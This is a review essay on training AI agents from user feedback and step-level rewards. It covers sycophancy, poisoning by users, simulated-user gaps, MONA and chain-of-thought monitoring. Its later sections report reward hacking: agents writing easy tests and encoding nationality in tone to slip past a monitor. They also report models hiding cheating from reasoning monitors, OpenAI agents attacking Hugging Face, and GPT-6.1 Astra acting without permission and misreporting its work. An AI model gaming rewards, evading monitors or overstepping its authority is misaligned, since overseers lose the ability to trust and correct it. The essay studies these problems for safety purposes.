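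OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and proposes giving much more weight to long-term satisfaction. A delayed rating would catch the false booking, because the customer would eventually find out, but it would also bring back the credit problem. The next message is useful for training largely because it arrives immediately, but the user may not yet know whether the work was good.

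OpenAI also changed how it approves releases. It promised to test for sycophancy and to block a release because of the model's behaviour, even if users in an A/B test like the model.

Some users may mislead the model on purpose. The revised *OpenClaw-RL* paper warns that false corrections or malicious instructions could poison an agent that trains on them directly, and calls for stronger filtering. An agent that updates after 16 samples is especially vulnerable, since one person could supply that many in an afternoon. The risk is greater if several people share the model, and one version in the revised experiments learns from three simulated users at once.

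### Privacy and consent

The revised OpenClaw-RL set-up uses eight graphics processors, far more than most people own, so a typical user's messages would have to go to a remote server for training. Wang and colleagues provide a confidential connection to it. Their software logs complete message histories and deletes the log at each update, but the model keeps what it has learned. They warn that a personal model may encode private information, which would make it an attractive target for attackers.

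Jin and colleagues use more personal data, summarising each user's preferences across many conversations. They leave methods for protecting privacy to future work.

Consent is also less clear than with a rating button, because someone who types "no, the other file" is trying to finish a task and may not realize they are giving feedback. The conversation may also contain information from people who never used the agent. If a real teacher graded homework with OpenClaw-RL, the pupils' work would become part of the training data, and the teacher's consent wouldn't cover the pupils.

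Jin and colleagues expect people to comment more if they know a model learns from their comments. Telling users this could therefore improve the training data as well as respect their choice, but it would also show anyone who wants to manipulate the model how to do it.

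## Training with simulated users

OpenClaw-RL adapted to a student and a teacher, both simulated by a language model. A simulated user costs far less than a person, can hold thousands of conversations at once, and can repeat a conversation from the same point with a different reply from the agent. Cursor objects that simulated users introduce their own errors into training, but these users also let researchers run experiments that would be too expensive with people.

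### A critic that can see the answer

In *SWEET-RL*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built two kinds of task that are hard to finish without the user's help. In one, the agent writes a Python function of up to 50 lines from a brief description that leaves out details such as how to treat unusual inputs. The simulated user can see a finished version of the function and answers the agent's questions in words, not code. In the other, the agent designs a web page, and the simulated user compares each draft with a target page and describes the differences. Each conversation lasts at most ten rounds.

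GPT-4o solved 16.2% of the coding tasks when it had to answer at once, and 40.4% when it could ask the simulated user questions first.

The coding reward comes only at the end and is 1 if the function passes all ten hidden tests, so it doesn't show which questions were useful. Zhou and colleagues therefore train a critic, a second language model that scores each of the agent's turns. The critic is given the finished function, which the agent never sees. If that function rounds prices down, the critic can score a question about rounding as useful.

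The critic's score for a turn is

$$A(o,a,c) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_l \mid o, a_{<l}, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_l \mid o, a_{<l}, c)}$$

Here *o* is the conversation so far, *a* is the agent's reply of *L* tokens, and *c* is the hidden solution. The ratio resembles the progress advantage of Oh and colleagues, since it compares a trained model with its starting version. To train the critic, Zhou and colleagues take two runs at the same task, one with a better result than the other, and minimise

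$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_t A_t^{\text{better}} - \beta \sum_t A_t^{\text{worse}}\Big)$$

where σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and β sets its scale. The loss falls as the turns of the better run add up to a higher total. Nobody labels a single turn. A type of question that appears mostly in the better runs ends up with a high score, much as enough receipt totals reveal the price of each item.

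The agent then writes 16 candidate replies at each turn of the recorded conversations. The critic ranks these replies, and training favours one from the top half over one from the bottom half. The simulated user doesn't have to take part again.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Coding tasks solved | Web pages closer to the target than GPT-4o's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 33.8% |
| Imitating successful runs | 28.2% | 38.6% |
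| Favouring better runs as a whole (multi-turn DPO) | 34.4% | 42.8% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| SWEET-RL, critic without the hidden solution | 31.2% | not reported |

The six-point gain in coding was measured on 1,000 test tasks and is probably real. The design result is less certain, because it was measured on 500 tasks and the pages' average similarity to the target rose only from 76.9 to 77.7 out of 100.

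The last row matters most for the debate about step-level feedback, because it shows that without the hidden solution, scoring each turn did worse than comparing whole runs. The critic's advantage came from knowing the answer, and most real requests don't come with a known answer. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a real collaborator may have only a general idea of the finished product. A developer could perhaps use work that users accepted in past sessions as the hidden solution, but the paper doesn't include a test of this.

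### Scoring a reply by where it leads

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a reply by simulating what would happen next. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays a user with a goal that the agent can't see, and continues the conversation from the reply. The score is the average reward over these simulated futures:

$$\text{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(\cdot \mid h, m)}\big[R(h, m, f \mid g)\big]$$

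Here *m* is the reply, *h* the conversation before it, *g* the user's goal, and *f* a simulated future. The futures cover only the next few turns to save computation, and two turns proved a good compromise. Math-Shepherd labelled lines of a proof in much the same way, by continuing the solution from each line.

The reward for a conversation has three parts:

$$R = \text{task success} - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\, 1) + \text{engagement}$$

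The middle term penalizes the amount of text the user has to read and write, with λ as the penalty's weight. Another language model rates engagement from 0 to 1.

For example, a user might want a function that splits a text file into words. The agent can write it immediately and guess whether to drop punctuation, or it can ask first. Say one in three simulated futures succeeds after the immediate answer, and two in three succeed after the question. With invented values for the other terms, the immediate answer might earn 0.33 − 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.43, and the question 0.67 − 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.07. A reward for the reply alone would give the question no credit for success, since it contains no code. Simulating the next turns also helps with the problem Cursor had when Composer asked questions to avoid risky edits.

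Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B this way and compared it with the untrained model, which they tested with and without a prompt telling it to ask questions. The table shows the version they trained with online DPO, which learns from comparing pairs of the model's own replies.

| Test with simulated users | Untrained | Told to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of document to the target article (BLEU, out of 100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
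| Code that passes its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Tokens per conversation about a document | 2,490 | 2,180 | 2,000 |
| Interactivity in document tasks, rated by a model | 46 | 62 | 92 |

The paper reports 18.5% higher task performance, but this is an average of relative gains. In absolute terms, the trained model beat the prompted one by two to four points. Its interactivity improved far more, which is less surprising because the reward included a model's rating of engagement.

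Training also changed when the agent asks questions. On a benchmark that labels each question as ambiguous or clear, the agent asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, and on about 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. So it became better at telling the two apart, but it also asked more needless questions.

Wu and colleagues then tested the model on people, which few studies of this kind do. They paid 201 crowd workers to write a blog post, story or personal statement over at least eight turns with one of the three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the untrained one, and people spent 10.4% less time. They spent 15.6% less time than with the prompted model, which participants complained asked the same questions "over and over".

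The satisfaction figure is also a gap in percentage points, between the 56.9% and 39.3% of people who rated their document 9 or 10. If the groups were of equal size, that gap is only about two standard errors. The workers also didn't need the documents after the study. Still, the result is direct evidence that training with a simulated user can help an agent work better with people.

Both papers train on single turns to improve the final result, so step-level feedback and outcome rewards are less opposed than the debate suggests. The tests or the target document determine success, and the turn scores only assign credit for that result to individual turns. *CollabLLM* also includes part of the user's experience in the outcome, by penalizing the amount the user has to read and write. Premise 3, that outcome rewards don't teach good behaviour at intermediate points, is therefore weaker when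 the outcome covers a whole conversation with a user and not just the finished work.

### Asking for many small decisions

In SWEET-RL and CollabLLM, the agent has to discover how to question the user. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a structure for its questions. The system helps a non-expert specify a website by splitting the request into a tree of topics, from the product's purpose down to details such as how to moderate reviews. At each end point of the tree, the agent asks the user to choose or rank a few options, and the user may also answer "don't care" or "don't know". The agent records the preferences, revises the rest of the tree to fit them, and finally writes a requirements document.

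The main test had 37 cases based on real websites. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, played the non-expert and answered from a detailed target specification. Another model judged what fraction of the target's requirements appeared in the document.

| Model writing the document | No questions (coding agent) | Ordinary conversation | Tree of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
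| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The paper's headline gain of 54% is for Gemini and compares the tree with ordinary conversation. Compared with asking the user nothing, the tree's gain is 19% for Gemini and under 4% for Claude. Both models did worse with ordinary conversation than with none, so more contact with the user doesn't help by itself.

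There is much less evidence from people. One hired non-expert worked through ten cases with GPT-5, and the documents came closer to the target as the user answered more questions. The researchers also had a coding agent build websites from the documents. A model judge scored the sites 0.338 without questions and 0.656 with the tree, while human judges, who saw only the sites that ran, gave 0.453 and 0.520. The human scores support a small improvement, about a fifth of the size of the one in the model's scores.

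Zhou and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to ask the questions. Its first reward used only the user's answers:

$$\text{UR} = -\frac{\text{number of "don't care" answers}}{\text{number of answers}}$$

If three of 12 questions in a series draw such answers, the series earns −0.25. The agent learns to ask about what matters to the user, without anyone judging the finished document. The paper calls this learning from human feedback, but simulated users gave the answers during training.

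This reward raised the average score only from 0.527 to 0.536. Adding rewards for progress at each topic and for the final document, both from a model with access to the target, raised it to 0.559. When GPT-5 handled the tree and the writing, the three scores were 0.616, 0.629 and 0.659. The agent also needed fewer turns as training went on.

The paper reports that both rewards helped with the three parts of the document left out of training. But with the models used in training, the user's answers alone lowered the score on two of the three. Most of the benefit came from an evaluator that knew the target, as with SWEET-RL's critic.

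### Where agents fail with a user

Agents would not need this kind of training if they already worked well with users. In *DeskCraft*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested 18 agents on 538 tasks in desktop software such as the 3D program Blender. In 386 of the tasks, the agent gets all its instructions at the start. In the other 152, a simulated user sends more messages when the agent asks a question, after a fixed number of steps, or when the agent says it has finished.

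| Agent | Instructions at the start | With a simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 31.6% | 27.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 33.8% | 25.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 20.3% | 24.0% |
| Best of seven general Qwen models | 12.9% | 12.4% |
| Best of eight models specialised for operating a screen | 11.4% | 1.3% |

The specialised models did almost nothing right once a user took part. That fits the idea that practice working alone doesn't prepare an agent for interruptions and new instructions. But Wang and colleagues built the interactive tasks from their harder workflows, where the specialised models were already weak, so the table can't show how much of the drop came from adding a user.

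Wang and colleagues also compared how GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.6 performed in different kinds of interaction. Both agents succeeded most often when the user corrected existing work, less often when the user interrupted them midway, and least often when they needed to ask for missing information. They rarely asked and usually guessed instead, even though Kimi's instructions for these tasks told it to ask when something was unclear.

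The comparison uses 17 correction tasks, 21 interruption tasks and 32 clarification tasks. The work differs between groups, and each correction task counts for about six percentage points, so the gap between corrections and interruptions could partly reflect the choice of tasks. The failure to ask is easier to interpret, because an agent that never asks doesn't receive the missing information.

In the Stanford records of coding sessions, people objected after an agent finished its turn far more often than they interrupted it. If desktop users behave similarly, the most common kind of intervention will be the one agents already handle best. The case for extra training is therefore stronger for teaching agents to ask questions they should ask but don't. SWEET-RL and CollabLLM both reward such questions according to their effect on the result, though neither paper tested its agent on desktop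 work.

### How closely simulated users resemble people

A simulated user may be more patient, clearer and more consistent than a person. An agent that trains with one could learn habits that fail in real use, such as asking ten questions in a row or waiting for the user to supply every detail. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) noted that direct comparisons of simulated and human users were still scarce, and several have appeared since.

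The most thorough study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), replaced the simulated customer in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, with 451 people. These participants and 31 simulated users received the same 165 tasks and dealt with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

| Share of the user's turns | People | GPT-4o as the user |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
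| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Many simulated users also gave their details up front, while a person might write only that they need help with a return. When something went wrong, the simulated users tended to try another approach politely, while people complained. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one.

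The objection is less accurate about clarity, since GPT-4o expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did, even when its instructions gave it no reason to be uncertain. Simulated users are hard to correct because they differ from people in several ways. When Zhou and colleagues told one model to behave more like the people in their study, some features improved, but its overall resemblance fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

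Training a model on real users' messages may not solve the problem either. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes work in which assistants did substantially worse with such models, and presents this as a sign that cooperative simulators had hidden real weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues tested four specialised models and also saw lower success, but they blame the simulators for following instructions poorly. One simulator sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. A low success rate therefore does not show that a simulated user is realistic.

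Even the people in this study were playing a role and had no order of their own at stake. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that the simulated user in τ-bench can't decline its goal, whereas a real customer can lose interest and leave. It also describes ConvApparel, a Google collection of 4,146 shopping conversations, in which a simulator told to quit when too annoyed still didn't behave like a person. If the simulated user never leaves during training, the agent is penalized too little for asking needless questions. *CollabLLM* discourages such questions with a token penalty, but one participant in its study still complained about having to repeat information.

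The effect on training depends on what the simulator gets wrong. SWEET-RL's simulated user gives details only when the agent asks, so the agent doesn't learn to expect them at the start. But the simulated user's preferences are complete from the beginning, unlike those of the web users who realised they cared about the brand of toothpaste only when they saw the agent's choice. An agent trained to extract a fixed answer gets no practice at helping someone form a preference.

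The τ-bench study also gives some support to premise 3. The benchmark's automatic reward checks whether the final database matches the expected one. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 to be failures or only partial successes. Known errors in τ-bench explain some of this disagreement, and participants may not have known the company's rules. Their ratings of efficiency and overall quality were nearly the same whichever reward the agent received, so an agent trained on that reward alone would learn little about how to treat a customer.

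Replacing the automatic reward with a model's ratings has its own risk, since GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than people did. If the model overrated every reply by the same amount, it would do little harm in training, because the algorithms compare replies with one another. It would be a problem if the model ranked replies differently from people.

Zhou and colleagues suggest running broad tests with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set to see whether the ranking of agents holds. The study with 201 crowd workers did this kind of check on a trained agent. Neither *SWEET-RL* nor *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* reports such a check for the agents it trained.

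## Approval of single steps as a safety measure

Some researchers favour step-level feedback for safety reasons. They worry that an agent rewarded only for results may achieve them in ways nobody would have approved.

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun made this case in 2022, in Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. Ought was a research organisation working on AI for literature reviews. One of their examples is an AI adviser for business decisions. A developer could train it on financial returns, so that it learns to choose whatever turns out well in hindsight, or train it to choose what looks good in advance to a supervisor who has AI tools for checking each choice.

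Supervising the process would help with tasks whose results come too late to train on, such as forecasting a vaccine's effects over decades. It would also remove the incentive to game a measure of results. Any such measure is only a proxy for what people want, and a capable system may find it easier to raise the measure by tampering with sensors or corrupting an institution than by doing the job. Uesato and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem in their experiments, where models trained on final answers more often reached a right answer through flawed reasoning. Ought calls process supervision "safety by construction" because people would understand why each part of the system is there. When OpenAI announced its own step-label results in mathematics, it hoped the method might prove both more capable and more aligned than training on outcomes.

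Stuhlmüller and Byun also predicted pressure against their approach, because once a developer can measure overall quality, tuning all the parts together will nearly always improve it. The parts then stop doing the separate jobs that people understood. DeepSeek's return to final-answer rewards fits that prediction, although a mathematics answer is much harder to fake than a business result.

### Why step scores alone don't remove the incentive

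*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) turned the idea into a training rule called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action *a* in state *s* that maximises

$$r(s_t,a_t) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=t+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-t}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

Here *r* is the reward for a step, *T* is the last step, and γ is a discount on later rewards. The second term is the total reward the agent can expect from the rest of the run. MONA removes that term and has the agent maximise

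$$r(s_t,a_t) + r^A(s_t,a_t)$$

where *r* with superscript *A* is an overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that the overseer expects to be useful.

It is easy to assume that any system of step rewards does this. Most don't, because the training algorithm adds the later rewards to the earlier ones. Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program, which the software grades with those tests. The overseer scores the tests, and with invented numbers the rewards might be:

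| Tests the agent writes | Score for the tests | Score for the program | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Correct but too easy | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The overseer prefers the thorough tests, but the sum is higher for the easy ones. To make the sum higher for the thorough tests, the overseer would have to score the easy tests below 0.5, and would probably do so only after noticing the problem. MONA trains the first step using only the scores for the tests, 0.9 for thorough and 0.8 for easy, so the agent learns to write thorough tests. It then learns to write programs that pass whatever tests it has.

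The software needs only a small change. It cuts each run into single steps, treats each step as a complete run, and applies the usual policy gradient.

Farquhar and colleagues tried a task like this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, on 1,149 short programming problems. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but ignored how much of the problem they covered. Both training methods used the same rewards. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained agent was writing tests too easy to expose bad code. It earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on tests it hadn't written. The MONA agent earned less reward and wrote better programs. Both agents had tried the exploit during training, but MONA gave its agent no incentive to keep using it.

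The score for the tests counted only a tenth as much as the score for the program. Giving it more weight would hardly have helped the ordinary agent, because the scorer couldn't distinguish easy tests from thorough ones.

### A loan decision in two steps

Another experiment measures the exploit more clearly. The agent read an invented loan application and summarised it without mentioning the applicant's nationality. It then accepted or rejected the application based only on the summary. A monitor, again a fixed copy of the model, penalised any reference to nationality in the summary.

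The researchers had rigged the data. The decision marked as correct matched the applicant's nationality every time, but matched whether income exceeded expenses only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality and relied on income and expenses would average

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

The ordinarily trained agents scored above 0.4, while the monitor's penalties stayed under 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. These agents had learned to pass on the nationality through the tone of the summary. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the agents' scores fell sharply. The MONA agents scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect their scores. The researchers did five training runs with each method.

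The experiment is good evidence that adding up future rewards can create an exploit across two steps, but weaker evidence that the monitor caused the agent to hide what it was doing. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so mentioning nationality earned a reward, but the agent still conveyed it only through tone. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

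The researchers had also planned for the exploits. They built an auction game in which agents could gain by colluding over several rounds. The ordinarily trained agents experimented with collusion but settled into normal bidding, as the MONA agents did, so the researchers couldn't tell from this game whether MONA helps. The language-model tests that produced exploits had only two steps, far fewer than a typical coding agent takes. The only longer test was a toy game on a grid.

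### Approval that doesn't depend on the result

Farquhar and colleagues then changed the source of the approval in the loan task. A fixed copy of the model made the decision from the agent's summary, and the approval the agent received depended on whether that decision was correct. Training was still myopic, but the exploit came back because the agent learned to write summaries that influenced the copy.

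Approval therefore has to depend on how good a step looks beforehand. The paper ranks several sources of approval from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer judges a step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the step would help the overseer finish the task | The agent can't use plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | The overseer may misjudge the step |
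| Asks better forecasters, for example through a prediction market | Forecasters may foresee an exploit and count it as success |
| Finishes the task in a simulation and checks the result | The agent may steer the overseer into completing an exploit |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulation | Most of the incentives of ordinary training return |

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second row to be the right choice in many cases.

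The team's post about the work, also called *MONA*, rules out step rewards that developers derive from outcomes. This excludes many of the best methods for credit assignment, including Math-Shepherd, MileGPO and CollabLLM. These methods give the agent credit for what a step led to, so they would also reward a step that set up a successful exploit.

Training on users' reactions has the same weakness when users react after seeing the result, because the agent may have made it look better than it was. A user who approves a plan hasn't seen any result yet, so plan approval in a tool like Claude Code is the nearest thing in ordinary use to the approval that MONA needs. Users also seem to pay real attention to it.

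Users pay much less attention to single commands than to plans, so their approval of each command would be a poor training signal. A developer who wanted approval for every step would probably have to use a model as the overseer, as Farquhar and colleagues did, and have people review only the plans.

### Limits of the overseer's foresight

In an interview with David Lindner of the MONA team, Filan (2025) asked whether this kind of training could produce AI that is smarter than people. In principle it could. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent does at least as well as an expert if the approval for each step equals the reward the expert would expect to collect by taking over afterwards. Unlike an agent that copies the expert, a MONA agent can do better than the expert, because it may find a good step that the expert can recognise but would not have thought of.

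But the overseer does have to recognise it. In the earlier choice between an educated guess and a hard method that usually goes wrong, an overseer who can't see how the agent would finish the hard method would prefer the guess. MONA would then teach the agent to guess. With ordinary training on results, an agent that sometimes completed the hard method could learn that it works.

Farquhar and colleagues give an example from Go. In a 2016 match, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move that top players at first took for a blunder and recognized as brilliant only after the game. An agent trained on those players' approval would have been very unlikely to learn the move. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so the move could only be good or bad play. In a task with an imperfect reward, a surprising action that scores well might instead exploit a flaw in the reward, and the overseer may be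 unable to tell whether it does.

A developer can compromise by counting the rewards of the next few steps and using approval for everything beyond them. In the grid game, the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, but it could earn more by interfering with the camera that ended the game. Counting more steps helped the agent finish the task but also made it more likely to interfere with the camera. When the approval was inaccurate, the agent needed rewards from more steps to do well, but there was still a range in which it finished the task without interfering with the camera. With a real agent, the developer wouldn't know in advance where that range ended.

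MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that fit inside one step. A model can win approval immediately with a flattering reply, as happened with users in the experiments of Williams and colleagues. A coding agent can write a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make the steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. Their advice is a reason not to treat an overnight run as a single step, even if that would be convenient for the user.

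An agent may also keep goals from other training. MONA doesn't reward it for planning an exploit across several steps, but it might still plan one if earlier training taught it to. It might also learn to propose steps that impress the overseer but achieve little. Outcome rewards carry a similar risk, and weeks of finished work are probably harder to judge than one proposed action.

Because MONA reduces performance, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025. They preferred closer monitoring because they thought developers could probably still detect and correct exploits before these caused catastrophic harm. This advice has looked riskier since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the incident that the company can't rely on isolated test environments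 alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI now monitors every internal deployment in which models use tools.

### Keeping graders away from written reasoning

An agent's step normally includes written reasoning as well as an action, and scoring the reasoning can teach the agent to hide its intentions. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers described reasoning models that cheated on coding tasks and often wrote down their intention to do so. Another model could read this reasoning and flag the cheating. But when the researchers trained a model with a penalty for stating this intention, it learned to leave the statements out and often continued to cheat.

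The result makes sense given the reward. Cheating still earned reward, and the penalty applied only to writing about it, so the model could avoid the penalty by not mentioning the cheating. Training therefore removed the evidence that a monitor needed.

OpenAI therefore tries not to score reasoning, but by May 2026 it had disclosed that some of its graders had done so by mistake. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, the company calls direct grading of the chain of thought (CoT) one of the clearest risks to monitoring, because a model may learn to write misleading reasoning.

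Accidentally grading the models' reasoning may have done little damage. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside assessment, covers the evidence that the reasoning remained useful to monitors, and its author mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. So grading the reasoning doesn't always make it less useful to monitors, at least not to a degree these checks could detect.

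OpenAI still kept the rule in the reinforcement learning guidelines it published on 29 September 2026, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* summarises. Under the guidelines, automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, but they should penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. Graders can thus punish cheating that shows in the agent's behaviour, while monitors that have no effect on the reward can still read the reasoning.

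This rule would exclude much step-level feedback. For example, if an automated grader replaced ToolComp's annotators, it could score the agent's choice of tool and the tool's input, but not the agent's reasoning. A process reward model could still check the solution a user receives line by line, but not the reasoning the model wrote beforehand, even if it looked only for arithmetic mistakes.

MONA can work within these limits. The agent could reason unseen and then propose an action, and the overseer would score only the proposal. Farquhar and colleagues would also let the agent explain the action before the overseer decides. They warn that this makes exploits within a single step more likely, since the agent can persuade the overseer to approve a bad action.

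Graders are left to score mostly what users also see: plans, actions, messages and finished work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model produced failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, then gave users a better view of the model's work and more control over it before restoring access. It also added monitoring of whole runs, which can catch a harmful sequence of steps that each look acceptable.

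Feedback on visible behaviour could cover two faults reported in a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI cancelled its release in September 2026, and thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report of the reasons. The model would go ahead with a task without asking the user's permission, and it wasn't always honest about what it had done. An overseer could mark down an unauthorised action as soon as the agent proposed it, before anyone knew whether the task would succeed. To catch a false account, the overseer would have to compare the agent's message with the log of its actions.
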